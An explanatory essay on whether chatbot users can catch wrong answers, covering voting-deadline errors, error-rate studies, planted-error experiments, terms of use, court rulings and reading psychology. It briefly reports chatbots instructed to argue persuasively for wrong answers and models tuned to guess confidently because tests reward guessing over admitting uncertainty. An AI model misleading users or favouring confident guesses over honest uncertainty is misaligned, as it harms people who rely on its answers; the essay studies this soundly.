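# Can ordinary users serve as a check on chatbot answers?

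## What it takes for a user to catch a chatbot's mistake

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in ordinary prose using large language models, programs that have learned from an enormous amount of text how writing tends to continue. Most of their answers are right, but the wrong ones usually look just like the right ones. Their makers tell users to check important information. User verification means anything a user does to find out whether an answer is right, from rereading it to consulting another source. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to measure how often people do this and how well it works.

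If Arizona election officials cannot match the signature on a mail ballot, the voter has a few days to fix the problem. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six chatbots about this rule in English and Spanish for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a report for the nonprofit Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Five of the six gave a deadline of five business days after Election Day in at least one language, but the law allows five calendar days for 2026. The election was on Tuesday 3 November, so the chatbots' deadline was Tuesday the 10th, while the real one was Sunday the 8th, and a voter who waited until Monday to fix the problem would have lost the vote.

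Nothing in that answer looks odd. It gives a specific number that used to be correct. Arizona gave voters five business days in elections for federal office until a temporary law changed the rule for 2024 to 2026.

To catch the mistake, the voter first has to notice that something may be wrong, which is hard when the answer is this ordinary. Then they have to decide that the doubt is worth ten minutes of checking. Next they have to find a page with the current rule. De la Fuente and her co-authors suspect that so many chatbots made the same mistake because up-to-date information was hard to find, and they urge election offices to remove outdated pages and old PDFs. A voter who searches may well find the same outdated page and become more confident in the wrong answer. Finally, the voter has to act on the correct rule instead of the chatbot's answer.

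People can fail to override a chatbot's wrong answer even when they already have the right one. In a transcript from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), one participant started with the correct answer to a reasoning question, then let a chatbot that had been right four times in a row argue them out of it.

A user who fails at any one of the four steps misses the error, so someone who got through each step four times in five would catch only about 41% of errors. Some people can skip a step. Someone who looks up every legal deadline out of habit doesn't need to be suspicious first, and an Arizona election lawyer doesn't need to search. But most people who ask a chatbot about signature deadlines have neither that habit nor that expertise.

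A user who notices a mistake must also work out what is wrong. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), 398 people judged passages that contained flaws and said what kind of flaw each one was. Some had used a standard chatbot, and others a version designed to make them engage before it unlocked. Judging by the reported figures, both groups spotted roughly half of the flaws. Of the flaws they spotted, the standard group classified 78% correctly and the other group 90%. A user who misidentifies a flaw can easily replace one wrong answer with another.

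### Why chatbots still get facts wrong

Researchers call a plausible false statement from a language model a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns from text. If nothing in that text distinguishes true statements from false ones that look the same, the model will produce some false ones for statistical reasons alone. Errors are likely with arbitrary facts, such as filing deadlines, because no one could work them out from a general pattern.

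The second stage is grading. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a one-in-four chance of being right earns a quarter of a point on average, so guessing scores better than admitting uncertainty. Developers tune their models to do well on such tests, which produces models that guess.

Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), those raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Training on these ratings makes answers more pleasant to read but removes the hesitation that might have warned a reader of a mistake.

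Better models will not entirely eliminate hallucination if a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues applies. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises the proof as showing that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs. The proof does not establish how often errors must occur on the questions people actually ask, which is the rate that matters to a user.

The Arizona error has a simpler cause, a change in the law. Web search should help with such errors, and it does. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, only a third of the answers that cited no source were complete. But the chatbots were inconsistent in ways that no user could predict. In Utah, voters must write a four-digit identifier on a mail ballot, but officials can fall back on the signature if it is missing. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned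 the fallback. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the four-digit rule, and only four of those explained the fallback. A user who tested the chatbot with the direct question and found it reliable would have been wrong to expect the same reliability on broader questions.

### How often it happens

Voting questions have received the most scrutiny in 2026 because of the US midterm elections. In the June test by de la Fuente and colleagues, 12% of the English answers to ordinary voter questions were outdated or inaccurate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, answering accurately and completely 89% of the time, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, at 61%. The researchers tested five of the six models through programming interfaces (APIs), so users of the ordinary apps may see somewhat different answers.

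The researchers found 18% of the Spanish answers outdated or inaccurate. The state mattered even more than the language, with 7% in Georgia and 28% in Ohio. They picked ten states partly because the rules there had changed recently or were in dispute, so the figures come from places where accurate answers are harder to give. They also asked each question only once, so the differences between states are approximate.

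Error rates differ in other subjects. The startup Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches for the New York Times, using short factual questions from a standard test. The AI-written summaries above the search results were right 91% of the time in February 2026, up from 85% the previous October, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) describes a test of five chatbots in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". For news, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) found major accuracy problems in 20% of answers and at least one significant issue of some kind in 45%.

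Part of this spread comes from the topics tested and part from what the testers counted as an error. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's voting test gives an error rate of 12% if only false and outdated answers count, and 29% if answers that left out something a voter needed count too. Length also matters, because a long answer is much more likely to contain at least one error than a short answer is to get a single date wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

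All of these testers chose their own questions. The nearest thing to an error rate for everyday use comes from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers real ChatGPT conversations from around the launch of GPT-5 in 2025. At least one major false claim appeared in 20.6% of answers from the older GPT-4o, 11.6% from the main GPT-5 model and 4.8% from the version that reasons at length before answering. Rates have probably dropped since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models ChatGPT switched to that month, has a factual error rate roughly 60% lower than its predecessor's. The company measured this on deliberately difficult prompts and warns that the results do not show how common errors are in ordinary use.

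For most everyday questions, roughly one answer in ten or twenty is seriously wrong, and the share is considerably higher where rules are local or have just changed. The errors have also become more mundane. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* reports that in 2024 Meta's Llama 2 model invented a service that let Californians vote by text message. Many adults would have doubted that claim, but far fewer would doubt a wrong answer like "five business days".

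### Four outcomes and how to measure them

An answer is right or wrong, and the user accepts it or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Justified reliance | Underreliance (a false alarm) |
| Answer is wrong | Overreliance (a miss) | Detection |

Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. The detection rate, which comes from the bottom row, is the share of wrong answers that users recognise as wrong. The false alarm rate, which comes from the top row, is the share of right answers that users take to be wrong. The table simplifies by treating judging an answer and acting on it as the same thing, when a user can suspect an answer and still go along with it.

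A user's detection rate, the share of wrong answers they catch, means very little without their false alarm rate, the share of right answers they doubt. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. A user who rejects every answer catches all 10 errors but also throws away the 90 right answers, so both rates are 100%. A second user catches six of the 10 errors and doubts nine of the 90 right answers. The detection rate is only 60%, but the false alarm rate is 10%, so this user is better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

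The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. Many studies ask people to rate how accurate each answer seems and then report discrimination as Cohen's *d*, which is the average rating of the right answers minus the average rating of the wrong ones, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the ratings. If right answers average 70 out of 100, wrong ones average 60 and the standard deviation is 20, then *d* is 0.5. A *d* of zero means that people cannot tell the difference at all, and a user who rejects every answer also scores zero. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even at 0.8, if the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly picked right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly picked wrong one only about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

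It matters whether users can tell right answers from wrong ones or are just suspicious of chatbots in general, because a change in attitude can improve one row of the table while worsening the other. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted chatbots more gave more accurate final answers when the chatbot was right and less accurate ones when it was wrong. A campaign that only taught people to distrust chatbots would therefore reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, and it would look successful in a study that reported only the detection rate.

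### Planting errors on purpose

Filling in the table requires knowing which answers were wrong, and records of ordinary use rarely show that. OpenAI keeps a set of ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error. But nobody knows how many errors other users missed, so the set can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

To test whether users catch mistakes, experimenters plant them. They write or generate answers, some right and some wrong in ways they control, and record how participants judge them. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), each participant saw an example of a conversation with a chatbot, judged it, and then learned whether the chatbot had been correct. Jones and colleagues let participants argue with the chatbot themselves. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with the chatbot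 for up to five minutes each. The researchers had given the chatbot hidden instructions to argue for the right option always, half the time or never.

Because the right answer is known, this method can produce findings that no survey could. When participants learned after each conversation whether they had ended up with the right answer, the always-right chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time, and the always-right one did no better, at 38%.

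One weakness of planted-error experiments is that they probably overestimate people's ability to notice mistakes. To collect enough data, experimenters put errors in half of the answers or more, compared with perhaps one in ten in ordinary use. Participants who keep running into mistakes have reason to start looking for them. The consent form in the study by Jones and colleagues even mentioned that some deception would be involved.

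The share of answers that are wrong also affects how often a user's suspicions are correct. Take the second user from the example above, with a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%. If half of all answers are wrong, 86% of this user's suspicions are correct. If one in ten is wrong, 40% are, and if one in a hundred is wrong, only about 6% are. The same applies to AI models. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tested whether they could spot errors planted in half of a set of medical physics calculations. For seven of the models, if only 1% of calculations were wrong, at most 9% of the alarms would point to a real error. A person whose suspicions are nearly always wrong will eventually stop acting on them, but a half-hour experiment is too short to show this.

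Experimenters also choose how obvious the planted errors are, and the detection rate for glaring mistakes is weak evidence of how often people catch subtle ones. Most of the planted errors in *MedPhysBench* were large.

Low stakes have the opposite effect, since nobody in these studies loses a vote or takes the wrong dose. Participants are typically students or people paid a small sum, they did not choose the question, and many would like to finish. They may well put in less effort than they would over their own ballot, so an experiment can understate how often people check when the answer matters to them. There is no good way to know how far this offsets the extra alertness. These experiments are therefore more reliable for comparing two groups under the same conditions than for estimating the absolute number of errors the public would catch.

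Many experiments also forbid participants to check outside sources, which is the most useful thing a doubtful user can do. Jones and colleagues told their participants, all psychology undergraduates in the first experiment, not to use Google or textbooks. When one admitted to consulting an outside source anyway, the researchers dropped that person from the analysis.

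## Where developers, courts and regulators count on users to check

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) requires ChatGPT users to check the answers: "You must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case." These terms took effect on 1 January 2026 for users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October 2025, goes further. Under it, Claude users should not rely on any output "without independently confirming" its accuracy. They also acknowledge that an answer can look accurate because it is detailed and still be wrong, as the Arizona deadline was.

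Google more mildly tells users of its generative AI services to use "discretion before relying on" what they produce, and not to rely on them for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. The discretion wording was still there on 30 July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Terms*, a page that tracks changes to companies' terms.

Microsoft's terms for Copilot, last updated on 24 October 2025, included the bluntest warning, "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only", while the company was seeking corporate customers for the same product, according to TechBriefly's *Microsoft faces backlash over Copilot warning in its own terms* (2026). In April 2026 a spokesperson called the phrase "legacy language" and promised to change it at the next update. ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms* also quotes the next lines, which gave the more ordinary warnings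 that Copilot can make mistakes and that users should not rely on it for important advice.

These clauses also determine who pays when an answer is wrong. ChatGPT users accept its answers at their "sole risk", and OpenAI limits its liability to each user to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is more. Anthropic's limit is $100 or six months' fees. Both limits apply only as far as local law allows, but under these terms a free user can recover at most $100, however much the wrong answer cost them.

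Companies that build products on these models take on the same duty and pass it along. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating output. An Anthropic contract clause, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Notice to Users Clause in Contracts*, requires business customers to tell their own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them independently. So the developer of the model behind a bank's chatbot may tell the bank to check the output, and the bank may then pass that job to its customers, who can't pass it on to anyone else.

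Anthropic's terms also make users responsible for all "Actions", meaning things Claude does on their behalf, such as operating software. A user can look up a deadline after reading a wrong answer, but checking an action after Claude has taken it may be too late.

Anthropic requires users to be at least 18. OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13, with permission from a parent or guardian if they are under 18. OpenAI gives users of all ages the same duty to evaluate output, so a 13-year-old doing history homework agrees to the same standard as an adult historian.

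Few people read terms of use, but most have seen the short notice under the chat box. ChatGPT's has long been "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use* similarly advises keeping a human in the loop for important work. Both leave the user to decide what is important. A later section covers whether such notices change what people do.

Developers also publish system cards, which are safety reports on new models. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 listed overreliance as a risk and warned that hallucinations can become more dangerous as a model improves, because users who find it right on familiar subjects come to trust it on unfamiliar ones. Given that warning, it is strange to rely on users' vigilance as a safeguard. Since then, developers have mostly measured the models. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 in everyday ChatGPT conversations, for example, cover how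 many false claims the answers contained, but not how many of them users caught.

### What courts have made of it

OpenAI won the first major American ruling on a chatbot's false statement, partly because of its warnings to users. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT produced a false accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost on 19 May 2025.

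Judge Tracie Cason gave three independent reasons for ruling against Walters, and two of them relied partly on OpenAI's warnings. First, she found that "a reasonable user like Riehl", who had seen repeated disclaimers and knew that ChatGPT invents things, would not have taken the output as fact "without attempting to verify it" (her order is quoted at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, 2025, on Eric Goldman's blog). Second, on fault, she counted both OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and its warnings in the company's favour. She also rejected the argument that releasing a chatbot known to hallucinate is negligent in itself, since that would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it was. Third, Walters had admitted that he suffered no actual damages.

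Riehl was close to an ideal checker. He sat on the foundation's board, found the accusation suspicious, knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's training data, and established within 90 minutes that the story was false. The court ruled on what a reasonable user in his position would believe, which is little guide to what someone who has never heard of Walters or the foundation would believe. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, points out that the court did not set a general test of the reasonable AI user, and doubts that disclaimers will still carry as much weight once people trust chatbots more.

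A year later a German court assumed a very different user. When someone typed a Munich publisher's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". That search returned an AI-written overview that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices and subscription traps. The overview had mixed the publisher up with unrelated companies, and its first listed source, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

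Google argued that users could follow the links and check, and that they knew not to trust AI blindly. On 28 May 2026 the regional court, LG München I (2026), accepted that this might be true but still ruled against the company. The judges said that a person who makes a false statement is liable for it even if readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the headline. The judges added that users normally had no reason to check the overview, because it gave no hint that it might be unreliable. They also said the feature would lose much of its point if users had to open every link anyway.

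The judges saw nothing in the overview itself to indicate that it might be unreliable, so they did not have to decide what a prominent warning would have achieved. The judgment is therefore narrower than ASIS International, a security professionals' association, suggested when it described the ruling as a finding that a disclaimer was not enough. Google announced an appeal. In a statement added to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), it maintained that its overviews "reflect" information already on the web. The judges had found that none of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other companies.

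The Georgia and Munich courts were asked for different things. Walters wanted damages, for which he had to prove fault. The publishers wanted an order to stop the statements, which German law grants without any fault. The courts disagreed about whether users check what they read. In Judge Cason's view, a reasonable user verifies a chatbot's answer, while the Munich judges thought an ordinary user reads it without checking.

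German courts disagree with one another too. On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries. According to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court reasoned that users understand such text as a summary of other people's websites, not as the search company's own statement.

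In the best-known consumer case, a British Columbia tribunal in 2024 ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The airline's website chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The correct rule was on another page of the same site, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

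Some of the pending cases involve readers less well placed than Riehl:

- In *Starbuck v. Google*, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot spread false sexual assault accusations against him, as Claims Journal (2026) reports. The Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July. That lets the case proceed but does not decide who is right.
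- In Minnesota, a company is seeking over $100 million because a Google AI tool allegedly invented a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general. Customers then cancelled contracts, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. If the company can prove this, it will have the damages and the believing readers that Walters lacked.
- A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* has the summary).

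Unlike the others, the pastor is a user, so he accepted OpenAI's terms. Walters, Starbuck and the Munich publishers were third parties who had not agreed to any terms and depended on strangers to check a chatbot's answers.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's detailed rule on human oversight does not cover most chatbot use. The rule, Article 14, applies to high-risk systems, which include AI for scoring people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants and grading students. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to the tendency to rely too much on their output, interpret that output correctly, and override it or stop the system. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Article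 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Those provisions roughly cover noticing, deciding, checking and overriding, and their drafters evidently did not expect people to do these things without help. A school that uses AI to grade essays needs a trained person to oversee it, but a pupil who asks a general chatbot to explain the French Revolution has to oversee it alone.

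For ordinary chatbots, Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. A provider could comply without mentioning that the system makes errors. The Act also requires makers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limitations, but for companies that build on the models rather than for chatbot users.

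The Act does not replace older law either. The Munich judges noted that it gives people a right to complain to a supervisory authority in addition to the remedies they already have. One of those remedies will expand under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, for products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. According to its preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, which may weaken disclaimers as a defence. But the directive compensates harms such as injury and property damage, not a lost vote, and it does not treat information itself as a product. Courts will have to decide whether a false answer is a defect in the software or merely bad information.

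### Three arguments that sound like one

"Users should check" can mean that users bear the loss if they don't, that their checking prevents harm, or that their complaints help the developer fix the model. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

The responsibility argument is about who should bear the loss from an error. How often users catch errors does not settle this, because a driver who runs a stop sign is at fault even if half of all drivers do the same. The answer depends on whether the user knew about the risk, whether they could have checked with reasonable effort, and whether the developer could have prevented the error more easily. A signed contract helps show only that the user knew about the risk, and it is weaker evidence of that when the person who agreed is 13.

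The protection argument is a factual claim that fewer people come to harm because users check. To support it, a developer would need to know how often users in ordinary use catch errors, how often they doubt correct answers, and how often those who catch an error go on to act on the right answer. Terms of use are no evidence for this claim. A company could win every lawsuit on the responsibility argument even if its users caught almost no errors.

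User reports can alert developers to an error even if very few users notice it. Suppose only 1% of the people who see a wrong answer report it. If one person sees it, the chance of a report is 1%, but if 1,000 people see it and react independently, the chance of at least one report is above 99.99%. Reports are therefore much more likely to reveal errors that many users see than errors in answers that only one person gets.

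A thousand users may be no better than one at catching an error that looks right to everybody, such as an outdated deadline, because their mistakes aren't independent. Anthropic stores a conversation when a user gives it a thumbs up or thumbs down, but a satisfied user who missed an error gives a thumbs up to a wrong answer. When users do report an error, the developer still has to tell it from false alarms, find the cause and fix it before many more people see the answer.

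Getting an error corrected can be slow even when the complaint is correct and comes from lawyers, as in the Munich case. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same accusations. On 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, the error had been fixed, and searches brought up a different overview that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The accusations were about the publishers themselves, so, unlike an ordinary user, they knew the claims were false and had every reason to persist.

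### Is it reasonable to rely on users?

There is a good case for relying on users to check answers. Users know what an answer is for, which developers mostly don't. A wrong date that is harmless in a pub quiz can do harm on a ballot, so it makes sense for the person who knows the stakes to decide how much care to take. No company could have people review every answer before it appears. Adults are also entitled to take risks, including trusting a quick answer because a slower one isn't worth the trouble. A developer that refused every question it couldn't answer with certainty would withhold many correct answers.

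The law can also use this division of labour to reward good behaviour. A defence of the Walters ruling published by AEI (2025), an American think tank, argues that the ruling encourages developers to warn users and invest in reducing errors. If a newspaper prints a chatbot's false accusation, it is an easier target for a libel suit than the developer, which seems right because its journalists are paid to check.

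People usually ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer, so an Arizona voter who understands how much the deadline matters still can't see that the chatbot has it wrong. The argument about volume is also weaker than it looks. The Munich judges thought Google could at least compare an overview with the pages it was based on, by automated means if necessary, and found that the company had not shown that liability would make AI search impossible. As for risk-taking, people can only choose a risk sensibly if they have some idea of its size. "Output may not always be accurate" gives them none, because it would be equally true of a chatbot that erred once in ten answers and one that erred once in ten thousand.

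Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcomed the Munich ruling as "the accountability we need". They worry that a company can present answers as its product and disown them when they turn out to be false.

People who are counted on to check an automated system can be blamed when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares them to the part of a car that is built to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest the failure takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, even though that person may have had little control over what happened. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room went out as though it had closed, because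 the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators relied on the panel, and much of the blame fell on them.

A chatbot user who gets a confident wrong answer is in a similar position, but has less training. Elish's argument implies that blaming the user after an accident doesn't prove the user could have prevented it. Users can still be at fault, though. Someone who pastes an unread answer into a court filing has been careless.

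In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for people to supervise algorithms used by governments, such as those that estimate for judges whether a defendant will reoffend. He concluded that people are mostly unable to supervise algorithms in the way these policies expect. He also argued that the policies make flawed algorithms easier to adopt, because human supervision reassures people and gives agencies and vendors someone else to blame.

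Green was writing about officials who make decisions about other people, so his argument only partly applies to chatbot users. A chatbot user chooses the tool and often bears the consequences, which makes the responsibility argument stronger than it is for a defendant who never chose the algorithm. The protection argument is weaker for chatbots, because officials have training, a defined task and a professional duty to get it right, and users often lack these.

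He would reverse the burden of proof. Before relying on human oversight, an agency would have to produce evidence that people can perform it and submit that evidence to public review. Under the same rule, OpenAI or Google could count user checking as a safeguard only after showing how many errors their users catch, with separate figures for teenagers if teenagers use the product.

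## Noticing an error in fluent text

Noticing that an answer may be wrong is the first of the four steps, and readers often fail at it even when they know the right answer. Psychologists have studied this failure since 1981, mostly with trick questions. The classic example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?"

### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although many of them know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson, who first demonstrated this Moses illusion, asked participants four questions containing this kind of error, after warning them that some questions might be unanswerable. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants who had the relevant knowledge still answered as though nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time.

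In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into true-or-false statements and put the wrong name first ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark"). Participants still missed 26.5% of the errors. In a third experiment with other names, more people missed the error when the wrong name was closer in meaning to the right one, and the illusion disappeared when Nixon replaced Moses.

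The best-supported explanation is that readers compare a sentence with their memory only roughly. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water, so Moses fits well enough, and "two" comes to mind before the reader has compared the names. Nixon doesn't fit, so the reader notices the error. Chatbots' mistakes are usually more like Moses than Nixon, because a language model writes what tends to appear in similar texts. For example, it might write "five business days" instead of "five calendar days".

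Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people notice a wrong name but are too polite to mention it. They gave 200 Americans 40 trivia questions, half of them with a wrong name or term, and included "This question can't be answered in this form" among the four possible answers. Participants chose that option for about a third of the distorted questions and about 2% of the normal ones. The researchers then asked directly for each missing fact ("Which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the Ark?"). When participants could supply the fact, they had still fallen for the distorted version 52% of the time.

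Paying students for accuracy did little to help them notice errors. In two further experiments with 613 students, some could win 30 cents for each correct answer and lose 30 cents for each wrong one, up to a total of €12. They fell for 7.8 of the 20 distorted questions on average, compared with 8.9 for students who had nothing at stake, mostly because they skipped more questions. They identified about as many distorted questions as the others did (9.1 and 8.8, a difference that could easily be chance). Higher stakes might still help, but this result suggests that caring about the answer makes people more cautious without making them much better at noticing errors.

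Readers are more likely to miss an error when the sentence emphasizes something else. Büttner's doctoral thesis, *Moses and the Ark* (2002), tabulates two decades of experiments on whether readers notice a wrong name, such as Moses in place of Noah. In a French experiment by Brédart and Modolo, readers missed 9% of the errors when the opening phrase highlighted the wrong name, as in "It was Moses who...", and 34% when it highlighted another word. A chatbot's wrong date may therefore be easier to miss when it is mentioned in passing, in a sentence about which form to send.

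People also catch more errors when they are looking for them. In another study from Büttner's table, van Jaarsveld and colleagues asked people to decide whether each question was accurately worded. Those whose instructions stressed accuracy missed 18% of the distortions, while those told to balance accuracy with speed missed 33%. Unlike a proofreader, someone who asks a chatbot when their ballot is due is looking for the date, not for errors.

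### Why easy reading feels true

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily someone takes in a piece of text. Familiar things are easier to process, so people tend to treat ease as a sign that they have seen a claim before, and familiarity as a sign that it is true. Chatbots write very fluently, which would be a problem if ease alone made a statement more believable.

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in red or blue, which were easy to see, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. Students judged the easy-to-see statements true more often.

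*Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* reports two online experiments in which participants read statements in high or low colour contrast. They read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them any truer. After combining these results with earlier ones, the researchers concluded that the effect of colour contrast on truth judgments may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

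Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, applied the idea to the Moses illusion. They gave 32 undergraduates the Moses question and a normal one, either in plain black Arial or in a hard-to-read grey script font. In the easy font, 15 of 17 students fell for the Moses question, compared with 8 of 15 in the hard font. But students also did worse on the normal question in the hard font, and by the same margin. It asked what country is famous for cuckoo clocks, banks and pocket knives, and 15 of 17 students answered correctly in the easy font, compared with 8 of 15 in the hard one.

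In a second experiment, 60 students answered a question about what swallowed Joshua in the biblical story, although the man swallowed was Jonah. The hard font cut the share who answered "whale" or "fish" from 47% to 23%. Correct answers to the normal question fell less than in the first experiment, and that drop could have been chance. The groups were small, but the results suggest that hard-to-read text makes people doubt their first thought whether it is right or wrong, so a hard font would raise both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

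Typefaces and colours are also very different from clear explanation in a confident tone, which is what makes a chatbot fluent. *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) describes a more relevant study, by Kabir and colleagues in 2024. ChatGPT got more than half of a set of programming questions wrong, and participants missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases. They often preferred its explanations to correct ones written by people, because ChatGPT's were clearer and sounded more professional.

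Repetition has the firmest evidence behind it. People rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they estimated the effect's size at 0.37, on a scale nearly identical to Cohen's *d*. The effect was smaller for news headlines, at 0.17. Someone who reads the wrong deadline in a chatbot's answer and then again on an outdated website might therefore find it more convincing the second time, even without reasoning that two sources agree.

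Knowing a fact only partly protects people from accepting a fluent error about it. Fazio and colleagues showed 39 people half of a set of 176 statements, some about well-known facts and some about obscure ones, then had them judge the full set. According to *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, which reanalyses the data, people tended to rely on how easily they processed a statement even when they knew the fact.

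A more basic theory is that people accept whatever they understand. *Illusory implications* describes the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's account, in which people first believe any idea they entertain and must then "unbelieve" it in a separate step. A reader who is busy or uninterested may never reach that step. Fluency theorists think people are less credulous than this and that a feeling of familiarity misleads them instead.

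On either theory, it should help to ask whether a statement is true when first reading it. Ye and colleagues found that when participants did this, the later effect of repetition fell to 0.10. The benefit seems to wear off after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. Readers who accept statements by default aren't being foolish, since most of what they read, from chatbots or anyone else, is right.

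### Three wrong answers and 5,151 readers

In the main experiment of *When Should I Trust This?*, Greta Warren and colleagues tested how well ordinary users can tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. They recruited 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly and showed each a screenshot of one question and one answer for at least 30 seconds. They used three questions, chosen partly on the basis of a survey to cover low, medium and high stakes, each with one right answer and one wrong one.

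| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| How to care for a snake plant | Water sparingly and let the soil dry out. Keep in indirect sunlight or partial shade. | Water every day. Keep in direct sunlight. |
| Acceleration of a 2 kg block when a force of 4 N pushes it along a frictionless surface | Divide force by mass: 2 metres per second squared | Multiply force by mass: 8 metres per second squared |
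| Dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure | Start at 100 mg twice a day, then usually 200–400 mg twice a day | Start at 500 mg twice a day, then usually 1,000–2,000 mg twice a day |

Each of these errors is easy to spot for someone who knows the subject. The wrong dose is five times the right one, though both versions end by advising the reader to consult a professional. Readers can catch the physics error without looking anything up, because the formula implies that a heavier block would speed up more from the same push.

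Participants rated accuracy from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong answers 3.63, so participants rated wrong answers, on average, closer to "mostly accurate" (4) than to "partially accurate" (3). The difference has a Cohen's *d* of 0.16, below the conventional threshold for a small effect.

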